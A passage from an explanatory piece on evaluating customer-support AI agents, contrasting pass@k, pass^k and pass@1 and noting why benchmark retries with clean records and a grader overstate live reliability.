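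Retries can also justify pass@k, but only if software can detect that the first attempt failed and that attempt did no lasting harm. Kimi-K3's rise from 57% to 94% over 20 attempts in ThinkingBox is a poor guide to what retries would achieve in a live inbox, because each attempt started with clean records and the grader identified which one had succeeded. On a real ticketing system, a retry starts with records that the earlier attempt may have changed, and there is no such grader.

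A more fundamental objection to pass^k is that no customer sends the same complaint 20 times. If the agent handles 99% of 1,000 messages successfully, about ten customers will have a problem, whether the failures are predictable or scattered. To forecast that number, the company needs pass@1 on a representative sample of its mail. Pass^20 on the same messages would make the agent look much worse than it would seem to customers.

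Pass^k is more useful when the company is deciding which kinds of message the agent can handle alone. If ten customers a week report a double charge and the agent has a 95% chance of handling each complaint correctly, it will handle all ten correctly in about 60% of weeks. That may be good enough for updating tickets, which staff can correct, but not for sending emails that could promise a refund.
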